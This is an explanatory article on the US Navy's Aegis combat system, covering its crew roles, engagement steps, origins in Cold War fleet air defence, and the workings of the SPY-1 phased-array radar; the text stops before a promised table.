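# The Aegis combat system and its doctrine-controlled engagement modes

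## What is Aegis, and who does what when a missile approaches?

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers. It joins a radar, computers and several kinds of missile into one system that defends the ship, and the ships around it, against attack from the air. It is named after the shield of Zeus. RCA, an American electronics company, developed the system, and Lockheed Martin builds it today. According to the Congressional Research Service's report *Navy Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense (BMD) Program*, Aegis was developed in the 1970s and the Navy first deployed it in 1983. The designers intended it to counter aircraft and anti-ship cruise missiles (which fly through the atmosphere, often low over the water), as well as surface ships and submarines.

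The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021), an official fact file, describes Aegis as a centralized, automated system that covers everything "from detection to kill". Its main sensor, the SPY radar, can follow more than 100 targets while searching for new ones and guiding missiles. The radar feeds the command-and-decision element, a computer program that keeps a track (a running record of position, course, speed, height and identity) for every detected object. A second program, the weapon control system, works out when to launch and how to guide the missile to its target.

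### Ships and navies

Every US cruiser and destroyer carries Aegis except the three Zumwalt-class destroyers. *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), counts 83 US ships as of 2025, made up of 7 Ticonderoga-class cruisers and 76 Arleigh Burke-class destroyers. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) lists 74 guided-missile destroyers, and the Navy is still retiring its cruisers, so about 80 ships is a reasonable figure for now. The total has hardly changed in a decade, but the number of cruisers has fallen. An older U.S. Navy count, from before fiscal year 2018, came to 84 ships, including 22 cruisers.

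Five other navies have a total of 24 Aegis ships in service. Japan has eight destroyers, Spain five frigates, South Korea four destroyers, Norway four frigates and Australia three destroyers. Canada and Germany plan to join them. Lockheed Martin, which makes Aegis, claims more than 120 ships worldwide on its page *Aegis Combat System* and includes Canada among the users. The national figures add up to only about a hundred, so the company's total probably includes ships on order or already retired. Aegis is also installed on land in Romania and Poland, to defend against ballistic missiles, and at a test site in Hawaii.

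### The room and the watch

The crew fights the ship from the combat information center (CIC), a dim compartment full of screens. Ziezulewicz (2025) reports in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* that 10 to 20 sailors stand watch there, led by a tactical action officer. This officer acts under the captain's authority, so the ship can fire without the captain in the room. A retired cruiser captain told Ziezulewicz that the CIC would look calm to a visitor, although everyone wears a headset, typically with a different circuit in each ear.

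The fullest public list of air-defense roles on an Aegis ship comes from a training simulation. Calfee and Rowe (2004), in *Multi-Agent Simulation of Human Behavior in Naval Air Defense*, interviewed five Navy air-defense experts and modeled the eleven people who handle air defense on an Aegis cruiser. The cruiser in their model also runs the air defense of a carrier group, so it has two levels of command. A force tactical action officer and a force anti-air warfare coordinator direct the defense of the group, while a ship tactical action officer and a ship anti-air warfare coordinator direct the defense of the cruiser itself. Seven specialists work with these four. On a ship that isn't running a group's air defense, the ship's own tactical action officer runs the watch. Titles and numbers have surely changed since 2004.

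Rank varies by position. A photograph from DVIDS, the Pentagon's picture service, shows a lieutenant commander serving as tactical action officer on a destroyer (*USS Mitscher (DDG 57) officer stands TAO watch in ship CIC*, 2025). A U.S. Navy (2024) photograph from the Red Sea shows an operations specialist, an enlisted sailor, at the anti-air warfare coordinator's console of USS *Gravely*. An operations specialist's work includes operating surveillance radars, identification equipment and communications (U.S. Navy, *Navy Enlisted Occupational Standard for Operations Specialist (OS)*, 2026).

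### One missile, step by step

Watermolen (2025), in *The shield of the fleet*, an article from the Navy's warfare center at Dahlgren, Virginia, divides the work into detection, tracking, engagement and firing, and says that Aegis completes all four in seconds. That describes the machinery fairly, but people have more to do than the four steps suggest, mainly because somebody has to identify the object.

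Suppose, for illustration, that a cruise missile flies at 600 knots and the radar first detects it 20 nautical miles away. The missile covers ten nautical miles a minute, so it reaches the ship in two minutes.

The radar systems controller, who operates the SPY radar, is usually the first person to see signs of an approaching missile. The electronic warfare operator may also see signs of it on the SLQ-32, which picks up radar signals from other ships, aircraft and missiles, including an attacking missile that searches for the ship with its own radar. Neither sign is certain. A former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz about a kind of false radar return that looks like an object approaching the ship at 780 knots and then disappears. Aegis filters out much of this clutter, but he warned that crews who get used to dismissing it could one day dismiss a real missile.

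Next, the command-and-decision element merges the sensors' reports into one track and assigns it a number. Other ships and aircraft may be tracking the same object, and friendly forces exchange tracks and identities over a radio data network called Link 16. The tactical information coordinator manages the ship's part in the network. Link 16 shows each ship objects beyond the reach of its own radar, but it can also spread mistakes. According to the same former commander, one participant can force an identity onto a shared track even if another disagrees.

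Now the team has to decide what the track is. The identification supervisor starts with Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), a coded radio query that a transponder on a friendly or civil aircraft answers with its own code. According to the U.S. Navy's *Division Officer Training*, an older course for junior officers, the reply can reveal the aircraft's type, unit, side number, mission, and altitude, and whether it is friendly military. If there is no reply, the track could be a cruise missile, which does not answer IFF, or an aircraft that, according to the course, may be hostile, neutral, or friendly with a broken transponder.

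So the team relies on other evidence. The identification supervisor can call the unknown aircraft by radio, first with a query and then with a warning. A watchstander with the call sign Red Crown checks friendly aircraft flying to and from the carrier, which leaves fewer unknowns. Calfee and Rowe cite earlier research in which air-defense officers matched a track against mental templates built from 22 factors, including speed, altitude, point of origin, flight profile and radar emissions. This matching can be quick: the former destroyer commander told Ziezulewicz that if an unknown track were flying towards the carrier at 10,000 feet and 340 knots, he would first think it was a US Navy F/A-18 fighter, and other systems would soon confirm it. A drone on the same bearing, perhaps somewhat lower, can look much the same. He said the checking is hard with a couple of aircraft and very hard with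 15 aircraft plus missiles and drones.

The ship anti-air warfare coordinator manages this process, and the tactical action officer makes the main decisions: whether to classify the track as hostile and whether to fire. In a carrier group, the force tactical action officer makes both decisions, although a ship's own tactical action officer may fire in self-defense when an attack is imminent. The captain can intervene at any point. On the advice of experts they interviewed, Calfee and Rowe set an upper limit per decision of 30 seconds for a cautious officer, 20 for a balanced one and 10 for an aggressive one. In 30 seconds, a quarter of the available time, the missile in this example covers five of the twenty miles. Taking 30 seconds to classify the track and another 30 to decide to fire would use half the available time.

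### Choosing a weapon

Once the team has decided to fight, it has to choose what to fight with. Watermolen gives the choice of weapon to the operators, while the weapon control system calculates the timing, the intercept point and the firing parameters. The main options, roughly from the farthest reach to the nearest, are these:

| Weapon | Reach | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SM-3 | Outside the atmosphere | Destroys ballistic missile warheads in mid-flight by colliding with them |
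| SM-6 | Long | Aircraft and cruise missiles; ballistic missiles in their final descent |
| SM-2 | Medium to long | Aircraft and cruise missiles; the standard air-defense missile |
| Evolved SeaSparrow Missile (ESSM) | Short to medium | Defense of the ship itself against cruise missiles that are already close |
| Five-inch gun | Short | Ships, shore targets, drones and other slower aircraft |
| Phalanx | Very short | A rapid-firing 20-millimeter gun with its own radar; the last weapon before impact |
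| Decoys and jamming | Around the ship | Draw a missile away from the ship or confuse its radar |

SM stands for Standard Missile, a family the Navy has extended over decades. Against a single cruise missile 20 miles out, an SM-2 would be an ordinary choice, with ESSM and Phalanx in reserve. SM-3 would be useless because it only intercepts targets in space.

The ship uses decoys alongside its missiles and guns. Nulka, a small hovering rocket, moves away from the ship and transmits a signal that resembles the ship's radar echo. Chaff, a cloud of reflective strips, creates a false target for the missile. In the U.S. Navy officer course, the captain or tactical action officer orders chaff or electronic jamming, and the electronic warfare team carries out the order.

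### Launch, guidance and the check

The order to fire passes from the tactical action officer through the anti-air warfare coordinator to the missile systems supervisor, who fires the ship's surface-to-air missiles and controls Phalanx. Most of the missiles are stored upright in the Mark 41 Vertical Launching System, a block of cells set into the deck. Each cell both stores and launches missiles, so the crew doesn't have to reload a launcher or turn it towards the target, and one ship can carry different missile types and fire whichever it needs.

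An SM-2 steers towards a predicted meeting point for most of its flight, using corrections the ship sends through the SPY radar. In the last seconds it homes on the target. This homing is normally semi-active, meaning that the missile carries a receiver but no radar transmitter. A separate radar on the ship, called an illuminator, therefore has to light up the target while the missile follows the reflection. SM-6 can home actively, using a transmitter in its nose, and then needs no illuminator.

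The watch team then checks whether the interceptor hit by looking for a track that stops, breaks up or falls. If the attacker keeps coming, the team fires again while it is still far enough away. Calfee and Rowe's simulation includes a simple version of this, in which the ship fires two missiles and then two more if both miss. Each missile has a 70 percent chance of an intercept, so the attacker has a 9 percent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of surviving the first pair and about a 0.8 percent chance of surviving all four.

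These are settings in a simulation whose makers simplified the equipment to keep classified data out, so they don't show how well the real missiles perform. The arithmetic also treats each miss as independent, which overstates the chance of stopping the incoming missile, because a wrong track or a failed illuminator would likely make every interceptor that depends on it miss. The team can fire a second pair only if it fired the first early enough. Time spent on identification leaves less time to shoot again, which is the main practical reason for handing some of the steps to a computer.

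How many people take part depends a good deal on how the crew has set up the system. Operators appear only once in Watermolen's four steps, at the choice of weapon, while Calfee and Rowe describe eleven people at work. Both descriptions can be true of the same ship, because an Aegis crew can write rules, called doctrine statements, that set what the computers do with any track that meets certain conditions. Depending on the rule, the computers may prepare the shot and leave the firing to a person, or fire unless a person stops them. The combat systems coordinator, one of the seven specialists in the CIC, enters these rules and switches them on and off.

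## Why did Soviet missile raids lead to Aegis?

Aegis grew out of a fear that the Soviet Union would fire so many missiles at an American carrier group that the escorting ships would lack the time or equipment to engage them all, even if they could shoot down any one of them. Navies call this saturation. American planners began working on the problem in 1957, and the Navy commissioned the first Aegis ship in 1983.

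A country without carriers can still threaten another country's. Tokarev (2014), in *Kamikazes*, writes that continental powers can either build a balanced fleet to win a battle at sea or take an "asymmetrical approach", building an unbalanced fleet that only has to stop the enemy from controlling the sea. Bombers and submarines armed with long-range missiles suit the asymmetrical approach well. In CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, then in charge of the Aegis ballistic missile defense program, said the expected attack was for Soviet warships and Backfire bombers to launch large numbers of anti-ship missiles that would reach the carrier group almost simultaneously. Hone, Smith and Easton, in *The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 1*, also include submarines among the attackers. Some missiles would fly high and others low, and aircraft would jam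 the defenders' radars at the same time.

Gussow and Prettyman's *Typhon* dates the beginning of the Aegis program to May 1957, when the Navy, worried about Soviet nuclear weapons and fast aircraft with supersonic missiles and jammers, asked for a study of fleet air defense. The Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University, which had led the development of the Navy's anti-aircraft missiles, finished the study in six months. Its engineers designed for the threat they forecast for 1970. People usually name the Soviet Backfire bomber as the reason for Aegis, but it entered service with Soviet naval aviation only around 1975, too late to have started the program. The Backfire later confirmed much of the forecast and made the program harder to cancel.

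### Terrier, Talos and Tartar

The ships that would have faced such a raid in the 1960s carried one of three missiles: Talos, with a range of more than 50 nautical miles, the medium-range Terrier, or Tartar, a smaller missile for destroyers. By the middle of the decade the Navy had more than fifty of these ships. The missiles worked so badly that they became known as the "terrible Ts", according to Emch's *Air Defense for the Fleet*. Emch, who worked on the problem at APL, describes an engagement that many people handled in turn.

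A radar operator watched a screen for blips and reported them aloud. Other sailors plotted the reports by hand in the CIC, where a senior officer judged the threat and assigned each target to a weapon, also aloud. A weapons operator then had to find the same target on another display and track it so that the equipment could send the target's position to a fire-control director, a radar that follows one target and guides missiles to it. The director's beam was only 1.5 degrees wide, so it had to search around the reported position. This took about 15 seconds if the crew had entered the target's height correctly, and usually 30 seconds or more if they didn't know the height.

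Emch puts the usual time from first detection to firing at two minutes. Gussow and Prettyman say it could take several minutes in bad conditions. Test aircraft frequently flew over ships whose operators hadn't noticed them, so the process never started.

Each homing missile also tied up a director from launch to impact, because it steered by the director's signal reflected from the target. A ship had two or four directors, so it could engage only that many targets at a time. The Navy couldn't add more because, as Gussow and Prettyman explain, the ships already carried as many as they could hold.

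### How many missiles could one ship stop?

A simple calculation gives a feel for the limit. The numbers are illustrative and don't describe any particular ship or missile.

Engagements possible = directors × (time available ÷ time each engagement occupies a director)

If a ship first detects a high-flying missile at 300 km (about 160 nautical miles) and the missile approaches at 1,000 meters per second, roughly three times the speed of sound, it arrives in 300 seconds. If each engagement occupies a director for 60 seconds, one director can handle five missiles in that time, two can handle ten, and four can handle twenty. With two directors, an eleventh missile would be a leaker, one that gets through the defense, even if every interceptor hit its target.

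The 60-second figure is a reasonable guess. According to Emch, an interceptor flying at twice the speed of sound needs a little over a minute to reach a target 20 nautical miles away. The totals are also close to those in *Aegis* (2018), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, which estimates that a heavily armed escort could kill perhaps 20 targets and an ordinary one 5 to 10, "assuming that the missiles actually worked". The blog also treats the number of directors as the main limit, so its estimate isn't independent confirmation.

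If anything, ten is too high. A two-minute reaction time leaves only 180 of the 300 seconds, which cuts the total from ten to six. Every miss ties up a director for another minute. The interceptor's range can also limit the total, because one that reaches 50 nautical miles, for example, can only hit the attacker in the last minute and a half of its approach.

Engineers couldn't fit more directors, so by this formula they had to start shooting sooner or occupy each director for less time. Cutting the time each engagement occupies a director from 60 seconds to 10 would raise the total from ten engagements to sixty. Aegis shortens this time by sharing its illuminators among several missiles in flight, since each missile needs one only just before intercept.

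### Missiles that come in low

Low-flying missiles leave much less time, because the curve of the earth hides them from the ship's radar until they are close. The distance to the radar horizon, in kilometers, is about

4.12 × (√antenna height + √target height)

with both heights in meters. The factor 4.12 includes an allowance for the atmosphere, which normally bends radar waves slightly downward. For an antenna 16 meters above the water and a missile at 5 meters, the sum is 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 25.7 km. No increase in the radar's power changes that.

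| Illustrative attacker | First seen at | Speed | Warning | Left after a two-minute reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-flying missile | 300 km | 1,000 m/s | 300 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Subsonic sea-skimmer | 25.7 km | 300 m/s | 86 seconds | None |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | 25.7 km | 680 m/s | 38 seconds | None |

A crew that takes two minutes to fire will therefore be too slow to fire at either sea-skimmer. Raising the antenna helps little. Doubling its height to 32 meters extends the horizon to about 32.5 km and the warning against the slower missile to 108 seconds, still less than two minutes.

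A faster reaction helps much more. If the ship fired 10 seconds after detection and the interceptor flew at 680 meters per second from launch, it would meet the slower missile about 16 km from the ship and the faster one about 9 km away. The 86-second case is closer to what designers had in mind in the 1960s. In Druggan's account, sea-skimmers came after the high-diving missiles of the Soviet bombers, and supersonic sea-skimmers came later still.

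On October 21, 1967, an Egyptian missile boat sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Styx missiles, a low-flying Soviet design. The sinking showed that a navy with little money could now use a small boat to destroy a major warship from a distance.

Older American ships had some defense against this kind of missile. Emch reports that in a fleet study begun in 1967, a Tartar missile destroyed a drone simulating a Styx in the first ship exercise where the crew had no advance warning. Tartar could stop such a missile if the crew found the target and assigned it to a weapon promptly. Emch and a naval officer, Commander Charles Hager, therefore looked for steps between detection and firing that the crew could skip when the threat was serious enough. The Navy introduced these shortcuts as "quick-reaction" modes. On the few ships that already had digital command computers, the change required only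 new software.

### Typhon, the first attempt

By then the Navy had already tried and failed to build a complete replacement, Typhon, which came directly out of the 1957 study. Engineers had previously designed a missile first and then fitted the ship's equipment around it, but APL planned Typhon as a single system of radar, computers, launchers and two new missiles. The long-range missile would reach 200 nautical miles and attack bombers and jamming aircraft. The medium-range missile would reach 40 nautical miles, with a reaction time of 10 seconds and a launch every 10 seconds.

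Typhon depended on the SPG-59 radar, which Westinghouse began developing in 1960. The radar steered its beams electronically, without turning an antenna, so it could search, track targets and guide missiles almost at the same time. According to *Radar Development for Air and Missile Defense* (2018), an APL history, the Navy needed beams it could reposition within microseconds to keep up with a growing number of targets. Accounts of the radar's capacity range from 20 contacts at once, in Hone and colleagues, to several hundred, in Gussow and Prettyman, who worked on Typhon. The lower number may refer to targets under attack and the higher one to tracks.

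Building the radar was much harder than designing it. The prototype needed 3,400 high-power amplifier tubes at a time when the transistor was still new. Hone and colleagues describe Typhon's radars as heavy, bulky and unreliable, and say they used a lot of electricity. In March 1962 a smaller experimental version at APL tracked two helicopters at once, which was an achievement for the time but far less than stopping a raid would require. Money was also short, partly because the Navy was paying to repair the three older missile systems.

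Typhon ended in stages, and historians' dates for its cancellation vary. The usual date is 1963, when, according to Hone and colleagues, the Secretary of Defense ended the project. The Navy cancelled the Typhon cruiser in 1962, told APL in January 1964 to stop nearly all remaining work, and ended tests of the radar at sea in 1965. Rear Admiral Wayne Meyer, who later ran the Aegis program, said "Without Typhon, there would be no Aegis." That seems fair, because although the Aegis antenna is quite different, the main idea of a computer steering one radar for every task came from Typhon.

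### Five requirements

In 1963 the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, asked for an Advanced Surface Missile System to do what Typhon had been meant to do. Seven industrial teams submitted designs, and the Navy recalled Rear Admiral Frederic Withington from retirement to lead a group to assess them. Flanagan and Sweet note in *Aegis* that the group was unusual in including people from the competing companies alongside naval officers and government engineers. The group combined ideas from the different proposals into one system. Flanagan and Sweet say that the system going into *Ticonderoga* in 1981 had substantially the same structure as the group's 1965 design.

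The Navy accepted the design, then studied for about two years whether it could share a system with the Army, which was working on the missile that became Patriot. The two services concluded that a fully common system wasn't practical, and the Defense Department authorized the Navy's project by 1967. Defense Media Network's *U.S. Navy Missile Defense* attributes much of the urgency that followed to the sinking of the *Eilat*. Since Withington had reported two years earlier, the sinking probably affected the pace more than the design. In December 1969 the Navy gave RCA the development contract, and the U.S. Naval Institute's index to Meyer's oral history dates the new name, Aegis, to the same month.

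Withington's group had drafted an operating requirement for the system. In 1969 the Pentagon approved a development paper with minimum values that the new system had to reach, and failure to reach one could lead to a review or even cancellation. Five requirements, which the program called its cornerstones, became the basis of the design:

- react fast enough to stop fast, low-flying missiles
- have enough firepower to survive a saturation attack
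- keep working through jamming and clutter (unwanted radar echoes from sea, land and weather)
- be available whenever the ship needs it
- cover a large enough area to defend the other ships in the group

Some of the five requirements for Aegis came from the failings of Terrier, Talos and Tartar. Flanagan and Luke (1981), in *Aegis*, find all five in the 1959 requirements for Typhon, so the Navy's idea of what it needed hardly changed in ten years, even though Typhon, its first attempt to build such a system, had failed.

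### Where automation came in

Of the requirements, reaction time led most directly to automation, a connection Druggan makes in the CSIS discussion. On an older ship, the crew spent most of the two minutes looking at screens, talking to each other, plotting and finding the same target again. A computer that detects an object and passes its position straight to the weapons removes most of that delay. The naval historian Norman Friedman argues in Defense Media Network's *Aegis Air Defense System at Thirty* that the close link between the tactical picture and fire control gave Aegis a much shorter reaction time than any alternative. He considers this one reason the Navy retired so many older missile ships soon after the Cold War.

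Firepower was another reason to automate. A ship with only two or four directors was limited to that many engagements at once, which a crew working by voice might just about manage. With many more missiles in the air, even a well-trained crew would struggle to keep track of which one was going where.

Jamming and clutter made it hard to see the targets. Emch describes a fleet exercise in late 1969 in which one side expected an attack from the south, and heavy strikes from the north flew over it unopposed. The attackers were visible in the radar video, but nobody acted on them. APL's studies of radar recordings led Emch to call human detection and tracking on screens "totally inadequate". APL was promoting its own automatic system, but the trials supported its case. In 1973 it tested automatic detection and tracking aboard the destroyer USS *Somers*, and a director could then lock on to an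 assigned target in an average of ten seconds.

The other two requirements, availability and coverage, did not involve taking decisions away from the crew. Engineers could improve availability with duplicate equipment and automatic fault tests, and extend coverage with better radars and longer-range missiles.

None of the five requirements called for a computer to fire without a human decision. In principle, designers could have automated only the steps before the order to fire. But against a low-flying missile, giving that order takes up much of the available time. The cautious officer in Calfee and Rowe's simulation could use 60 of the 86 seconds available against the slower sea-skimming missile, and the faster missile would hit the ship before the officer had finished. The reaction-time requirement therefore gave designers a strong reason to make automatic firing possible. By 1981, Flanagan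 and Luke described a radar system that allowed engagements from detection to interception "without operator intervention".

Some early evidence also suggested that officers would work with a computer. In 1961 and 1962 APL had naval commanders fight a week of simulated air battles under jamming, with a computer recommending how to defend the force. Emch says their responses strongly suggested that they welcomed the recommendations. But the commanders could ignore them, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would let a computer fire.

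### Wayne Meyer and the struggle for a ship

Meyer, then a captain, took over the Aegis project in 1970. His best-known rule was "build a little, test a little, learn a lot", which made sense after Typhon, where the Navy had attempted several large technical advances at once. Over the next few years he gained responsibility for the SM-2 missile, for integrating the ship's other weapons and sensors, and finally for building the ships.

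Cost was the first problem. The Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, wanted to replace a large number of aging escorts, and Aegis was using up much of the Navy's engineering development budget. In December 1971 he asked about a smaller, cheaper version, which Meyer's office had already considered and rejected. Zumwalt then thought about cancelling Aegis, but this would have left the Navy without a new medium-range air defense system. Auditors praised the project's management in March 1972, and in July flights of the Navy's own Harpoon anti-ship missile showed how capable such weapons were becoming. Zumwalt approved a production schedule that November.

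The next dispute, over what kind of ship should carry Aegis, nearly ended the program. In 1974 Congress passed a law calling for nuclear power in major warships of the strike forces. The Office of the Secretary of Defense objected that nuclear ships, at a projected $600 million each, would be too expensive to buy in useful numbers, and in January 1975 it decided to request no money for Aegis ships in the next budget. Congress also threatened to withhold funds until the Navy had tested the system under operational conditions and shown that sailors could maintain it at sea without outside help.

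After trials on land in New Jersey, the Navy installed the first Aegis development model on *Norton Sound*, a converted seaplane tender that had carried the Typhon radar a decade earlier. On May 16, 1974, the system automatically detected, tracked and engaged two drone aircraft, and one of the missiles struck its drone directly. By 1981 *Norton Sound* had used Aegis to engage more than 50 targets, and Flanagan and Luke report an "extraordinary success rate". Their ties to APL, which advised the program, are a reason for some caution. More importantly, engaging 50 targets over several years is a much easier test than engaging ten or twenty that arrive within five minutes.

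Despite good test results, the argument over propulsion continued until a compromise in September 1975. President Ford promised to justify in writing the need for an Aegis ship powered by gas turbines, and House and Senate negotiators agreed to continue the program. The Navy chose the hull of its existing Spruance-class destroyer for the ship, which Congress authorized in 1977.

Hone, Smith and Easton's *The Politics of Developing the Aegis Combat System, Pt. 2* reports a claim by one of Meyer's former deputies that there would have been no Aegis ship without Meyer, though loyalty may have influenced that view. Meyer kept the project efficient enough to survive its critics, but he couldn't decide which ship would carry Aegis. Hone and colleagues also credit Ford and Vice Admiral James Doyle, who persuaded the next Chief of Naval Operations to accept the Spruance hull.

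The Navy commissioned USS *Ticonderoga* in January 1983, about twenty years after the request for a successor to Typhon. Critics soon disputed the results of the ship's first missile-firing trials.

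## How does the SPY-1 radar search, track and guide missiles at once?

SPY-1 searches, tracks and guides missiles with one narrow beam, which it switches between these tasks many times a second. Flanagan and Luke write that only one pulsed beam exists at any instant, while the Federation of American Scientists' page *AN/SPY-1 Radar* describes beams going out in all directions simultaneously. Flanagan and Luke are probably right, since they worked at the laboratory that advised the program. The switching would look simultaneous on a display.

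### Steering a beam without turning the antenna

Frank and O'Haver, in *Phased Array Antenna Development at the Applied Physics Laboratory*, explain that radio waves from a distant source reach a dish antenna as a flat front. When the dish points at the source, its shape gives every part of that front an equally long path to the focus, where the signals add up. If the dish points elsewhere, the path lengths differ and the signal weakens. The ship therefore has to turn the dish to search in a new direction, and a rotating radar returns to the same target only every few seconds.

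A phased array has a flat face with thousands of radiating elements. Each element has a phase shifter, which delays the wave by an adjustable fraction of a cycle. The waves reinforce each other straight ahead if all the elements transmit in step, and off to one side if each element transmits slightly later than its neighbor. Reception works the same way in reverse.

The angle of the beam follows from geometry. In a direction θ away from straight ahead, the waves from two neighboring elements differ in path length by d × sin θ, where d is the distance between the elements. The phase shifters have to make up that difference, so

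sin θ = λΔφ / (2πd)

where λ is the wavelength and Δφ is the phase difference between neighbors, in radians.

SPY-1 works in the S band, at wavelengths of about 7.5 to 10 centimeters. The published size of the antenna implies that its elements are roughly 5 centimeters apart. At a wavelength of 9 centimeters, a phase difference of 100 degrees (1.745 radians) between neighboring elements gives sin θ = (9 × 1.745) / (6.283 × 5) = 0.5, so the beam points 30 degrees to the side. The phase settings along a row are 0, 100, 200, 300 and then 40 degrees, because 400 degrees is one full cycle plus 40.

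The early phase shifters had 5-bit controls, according to GlobalSpec's *Phased Array Systems*. That gives 32 settings 11.25 degrees apart, so a phase shift of 100 degrees would be rounded to 101.25. Across thousands of elements, most of these errors cancel out. Changing all the settings takes microseconds.

### Four faces

A flat array can't steer its beam all the way round. At 45 degrees to the side, the face presents only 71 percent of its width to the target, which makes the beam broader and weaker. SPY-1 therefore has four fixed octagonal faces, each about 3.7 meters across and covering a quarter of the horizon. GlobalSpec lists 4,352 receiving elements on each face of the early version, of which 4,096 also transmit.

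Vacuum tubes supply the radar's transmitting power. SPY-1A, the first production version, had 32 tubes of 132 kilowatts each, for a total of 4.2 megawatts, and published figures for peak power range from four to six megawatts. Average power is about 58 kilowatts, because the radar spends most of its time receiving rather than transmitting. Frank and O'Haver note that the radar loses little performance if one or two tubes fail, and that sailors can replace them at sea. Losing one of the 32 tubes reduces the power by about 3 percent. Since an echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, the range falls by less than 1 percent.

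Published ranges lie between 175 and 200 nautical miles (324 to 370 km), but the range depends on the target. If such a figure assumes an aircraft, the same fourth-power rule means that the radar would detect a missile reflecting one-hundredth as much at only about a third of the distance, or roughly 100 km. Detecting the illustrative raid at 300 km is therefore optimistic. A published range of 45 nautical miles (83 km) against sea-skimming missiles also calls for caution, because with an antenna 16 meters above the water, a missile that far away would have to fly at about 260 meters to be above the radar horizon in normal air.

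### A budget of time and energy

The radar can move its beam in microseconds, but it has to wait much longer for an echo. To find out whether anything is 324 km away, it has to listen for 2.2 milliseconds, the time radio waves take to travel there and back. *Integrated Air and Missile Defense Resource Management* (Smouse, Liu and Sylvester, 2020) treats a radar's time and radio energy as scarce resources to schedule.

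An antenna 3.7 meters wide transmitting 9-centimeter waves makes a beam about 1.5 degrees wide, so covering the sky from horizon to horizon takes about 9,000 beam positions. At 2.2 milliseconds each, one complete search takes about 20 seconds, even if the radar does nothing else. Searching only the horizon is much faster because it takes about 240 positions, and the radar needs to wait only half a millisecond for echoes at each, since any low-flying target it can detect must be close.

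The next table combines these figures with invented rates for the radar's other work and an assumed time of one millisecond for each look at a track or message to a missile.

| Job | Quiet watch | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon search | Once a second: 12% | Twice a second: 24% |
| Tracking 100 objects | One look a second each: 10% | Five looks a second at 40 attackers, one at the other 60: 26% |
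| Updates to interceptors | None: 0% | Four a second to each of 40 missiles: 16% |
| Left for searching the whole sky | 78% | 34% |
| Time for one complete search | 26 seconds | 59 seconds |

During an attack, a new missile approaching at 1,000 meters per second could fly nearly 60 km between searches of the same patch of sky. Searching the threatened side more often would shorten that distance, but the radar would then search the other sides less often.

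Energy is limited too. Detecting the same object at twice the distance takes sixteen times the energy, so the radar needs longer pulses or more of them. Coding a long pulse keeps it from blurring the distance measurement. Phillips (1981), in *Advanced Multi-Function Array Radar*, gives the example of a 100-microsecond pulse that still measures time to 0.2 microseconds, or about 30 meters in distance.

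The computer has to choose the next job hundreds of times a second. Smouse and colleagues describe a scheduler based on the rule "earliest deadline first", under which a missile update due in 5 milliseconds goes ahead of a tracking job due in 40. The scheduler also fits in enough searching to complete each search within the desired time.

Unlike the scheduler described above, the one in *An ADA Model of the AEGIS Radar Scheduler* (Purdum, 1986) is modeled on the SPY-1A's. Purdum wrote the model as a student at the Naval Postgraduate School. His program takes waiting jobs by priority, assigns each beam to one of the four faces, checks it against the crew's radar settings and the hardware's limits, and measures how heavily loaded the radar is. Purdum warned that the programs should not be considered validated, so they show the steps involved but not how well the real radar performs.

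### From an echo to a track

SPY-1's signal processor compares each echo with the background noise and reports a detection if the echo is strong enough, whereas on older ships a sailor had to notice a blip. The radar then almost immediately checks the same place again. If the object is still there, the computer opens a track, predicts where the object will be next, and schedules another look at that spot. Engineers call the result a firm track.

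The second look matters because random noise sometimes resembles an echo. If the radar divides each of the 9,000 beam positions into 1,000 steps of distance, there are nine million places for a false detection. With a one-in-a-million chance at each, a complete search produces about nine. Checking all nine takes around 20 milliseconds. The chance that noise will resemble an echo in the same place again is one in a million, so noise almost never creates a false track.

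A rotating radar can also check a detection, but only when its antenna comes round again. At four seconds per turn, two more looks take eight seconds, about a fifth of the 38 seconds of warning against the supersonic sea-skimmer in the earlier example.

A track also has to be more precise than the beam, which is 2.6 km wide at 100 km. The antenna therefore compares the echo received by different parts of its face. The differences show how far the target is from the center of the beam and in which direction.

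Checking twice doesn't remove echoes from hills or rain, because they appear every time. APL faced this problem in the late 1960s with an experimental forerunner of SPY-1 that it built on a laboratory roof. Phillips describes a 1969 trial during heavy rain from Hurricane Camille, when echoes from rain and land filled the raw display. Processing the coded pulses removed the rain echoes, but echoes from nearby ground still overloaded the computer's detection channels. Blocking automatic detection close to the site allowed the computer to track aircraft farther out. Finally, the radar used a mode that cancels echoes from stationary objects, and automatic tracking then worked in the blocked zone too.

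Phillips concluded that the operator needed only to establish zones and doctrine. The trial supports this conclusion for detecting and tracking aircraft, although it was a demonstration at one site on land. The crew still has to identify each aircraft, because a firm track doesn't show whose it is.

### Guiding the missile

Once the ship has fired, SPY-1 tracks the interceptor as well. *AN/SPY-1 Radar System*, from a Navy training manual, lists mid-course guidance of the SM-2 interceptor among the radar's functions. If the attacker turns, the computer calculates a new meeting point and sends the interceptor a correction.

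An enemy could try to jam the messages between the ship and its missile. According to Wilkinson (2001), APL helped develop a jam-resistant link, and engineers matched it to the SPY-1 waveform. On the Arleigh Burke destroyers, the main radar antenna sends the messages, while earlier ships needed separate transmitters.

Mid-course guidance only has to bring the missile close to the target. If the radar locates a target to within a thirtieth of the beam's width, for example, the error at 100 km is still almost 90 meters. An illuminator takes over for the last few seconds. On Aegis ships this is the SPG-62, a dish that turns mechanically and uses shorter waves than SPY-1. A cruiser has four and an Arleigh Burke destroyer has three. After each intercept, the dish turns to the next target.

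### How many engagements does that allow?

In the illustrative raid, attackers first detected at 300 km arrive after 300 seconds. If each engagement occupies an illuminator for 10 seconds, a cruiser has

4 × (300 ÷ 10) = 120 slots

compared with ten for the older ship with two directors. A destroyer with three illuminators has 90.

No ship could use all 120, because the attackers are out of the interceptors' range for most of the 300 seconds. If the interceptors can reach 100 km, the first intercept comes 200 seconds after detection, and illumination for it starts at 190 seconds. The next table also includes the two sea-skimmers from the earlier example, again with a ten-second reaction and an interceptor flying at 680 meters per second.

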